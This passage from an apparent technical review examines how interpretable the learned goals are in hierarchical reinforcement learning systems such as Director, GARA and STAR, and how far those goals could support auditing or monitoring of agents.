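| DeepMind Lab | The animation that plays when the agent collects an object and teleports | Collected the object |
| Crafter | More wood in the inventory, then a pickaxe and a sword; later a cave, and at night a shelter | Collected wood and made the tools |
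| Walking robot | A body leaning forward with both feet off the ground, above a shifting floor pattern | Stood up and walked |

Some of these images reveal more than the behaviour alone. In DeepMind Lab, the manager's target was the animation that follows success, although an observer would assume it was the object. In Crafter, the inventory display at the bottom of the screen makes the materials and tools in the goal easy to identify.

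The images can also leave out important parts of a goal. Hafner and colleagues point out that a still image cannot show velocity, although the latent goal can contain it. They think the walking robot's manager probably sets goals that include high forward speed as well as a leaning pose, but this is an inference from the task and the design. Two goals could produce the same image even if one was for leaning and the other for running. A second decoder, trained to estimate speed from the latent state, might recover the missing speed.

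Other examples show how hard it can be to predict behaviour from an image. For a simulated humanoid, the manager's goals showed an extended pose with open arms, and the worker responded with energetic forward jumps. In *Pong*, the manager's goal image showed a higher score. An observer can infer the purpose from that image, but not how the worker will move its paddle.

It is also unclear which parts of an image matter. In Crafter, the manager's goals generally specified the surroundings less than the inventory, but the decoder still has to fill in the whole image, so an observer might take a tree in the background as part of the plan. Hafner and colleagues suggest that future managers could use masks to specify only the relevant parts of a state, which would also show observers what to ignore. *Hierarchical Goal Abstractions via Learned Subset Relations* addresses a related problem: a goal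 given as an observation can be too concrete, requiring every pixel to match exactly, or too ambiguous. It proposes a learned space in which goals range from concrete to abstract.

Director's images come from episodes in which the manager chose the goals, so they don't show what would happen if a person replaced a goal. The researchers interpreted the images themselves. The paper's checklist marks the questions about research with human subjects as not applicable, so the claim that the goals are interpretable rests on the published examples, not on a test with observers.

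### Regions instead of points

Some learned goal spaces stay readable because each goal is a region in ordinary coordinates. *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Reachability Analysis* (Zadem, Mover and Nguyen, 2023) introduced GARA, which divides the state space into boxes. The manager picks a box, and the worker tries to enter it. GARA starts with one box covering the whole space and splits it according to what the worker can do.

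Suppose the worker starts somewhere in a large box and tries to go right. From the upper half it gets into the next corridor, but from the lower half it ends up elsewhere. These starting points have different consequences, so GARA splits the box in two. The longer paper, *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Set-Based Reachability Analysis*, describes the procedure in detail:

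1. A neural network learns to predict where the worker will be $k$ steps after it sets off from a given state towards a given box.
2. A verification tool estimates the full range of these predictions for all the states in the starting box.
3. If nearly all of that range lies inside the target box, or nearly all of it lies outside, GARA leaves the starting box alone.
4. Otherwise, it cuts the starting box in half along one variable and repeats the analysis on each half.

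GARA waits until the network's prediction errors have settled, which suggests the worker's behaviour has become stable. The finished boxes form a graph that links each box to those the worker can reach from it.

Zadem and colleagues tested GARA in a U-shaped maze where the state is a two-dimensional position and velocity. GARA first separated the left half, which the agent had explored most. It then marked off the states in the top-left corner where the agent was moving right, a good starting point for reaching the other side. The final map had smaller boxes on the right, around the exit. Arrows on the map show the direction of the required velocity, which Director's images cannot show.

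Over 20 runs, GARA's success rate approached that of a system with hand-drawn regions, while the team's own version of HIRO did not learn the task in the same time. The published map comes from one randomly selected run, which avoids picking the best-looking map but doesn't show whether other runs divided the maze in the same way.

Regions that look natural to a person are not always the best for the worker. When Zadem and colleagues transferred GARA's map to a larger, N-shaped maze and let it keep changing, the system learned faster and performed better than one with hand-drawn regions. They think the hand-drawn regions were too coarse, especially in the middle of the maze.

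GARA links its display to the worker's behaviour more closely than the other systems do, because it sets the boundaries by what the worker can reach. The link is still approximate, because the prediction network can be wrong and because after each episode GARA re-examines only the boxes from which the agent has just made a transition. Boxes also become hard to draw as the number of variables grows, and Zadem and colleagues expect them to be insufficient in high-dimensional environments.

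Zadem, Mover and Nguyen extended the approach to the simulated ant with STAR in *Reconciling Spatial and Temporal Abstractions for Goal Representation* (2024). GARA could not solve the Ant Maze, and they argue that GARA's large early regions are often too far away for the worker to learn to reach. STAR therefore adds a middle level. The top level picks a region, the middle level picks a nearer state on the way to it, and the bottom level controls the joints. Averaged over ten runs, STAR learned faster and succeeded more often than GARA, HIRO, HRAC and LESSON.

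To see how the top level's choices developed, Zadem and colleagues mapped the regions it visited after 1, 2 and 3 million training steps, averaging five evaluations each time. The regions became smaller around tight corners, and the final route stayed close to the obstacles and passed through the maze's opening.

The map of regions does not show exactly what each level is rewarded for. The middle level's reward depends on the ant's distance from the centre of the region, whether or not the ant is inside. If the region is a square from (0, 0) to (8, 8), an ant outside it at (4, 8.5) gets a higher reward than an ant inside it at (7.9, 7.9), because it is 4.5 units from the centre rather than about 5.5. The bottom level's reward depends on the middle level's goal, which the map does not show.

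STAR also depends on coordinates that its designers chose. In the Ant Maze these are $x$ and $y$, so a flat map can show every region in full. In another task, the ant must look at a camera before a barrier will open, and the goal space has $x$, $y$ and three orientation angles. A flat map of that space would omit the direction the ant has to look.

### Using goals for auditing

Hafner and colleagues suggest that people could use Director's decoded goals to audit failures after they happen. They add that a person or an automated monitor might also be able to intervene in some situations, though Director does not directly address the safety problems of using such systems in the real world.

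A person would find it difficult to monitor Director's goals live at its usual speed. In the ant mazes, the agent takes 50 steps per second and its manager sets a goal every 8 steps, or one every 0.16 seconds. A 3,000-step episode lasts one minute and contains 375 goals. Many successive goals may look alike, but an observer would still need a program to pick out the unusual ones.

An audit after the event avoids the time pressure, but the record could be misleading. If a robot hit someone because its goal included a dangerously high speed, the decoded image might show only an ordinary walking pose. The auditor would need to know what the decoded images leave out and how often the worker follows its goals.

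An experiment could measure how much the goals help people predict where the robot will be at the end of the goal interval. One group of observers would see the robot's current state and its goal, a second only the state, and a third the state with a goal from another episode. The second group is necessary because an ant robot in a corridor is fairly predictable even without seeing its goal. If that group were right 80% of the time and the first group 85%, the goals would have added only 5 percentage points. The third group would show how easily a plausible but wrong goal can mislead people.

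Goals written in words need no decoder, but the other three tests still apply. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes that an explicit subgoal format does not by itself determine how stable the learned division into subtasks will be. For example, an agent could write a clear subgoal and abandon it one step later.

To intervene, a person also has to know what a replacement goal would make the worker do. GARA's prediction network could help, because it estimates where the worker would end up for any starting state and target region. A person could compare several regions before choosing one, but the estimates would be least reliable for regions the worker has rarely tried to reach.
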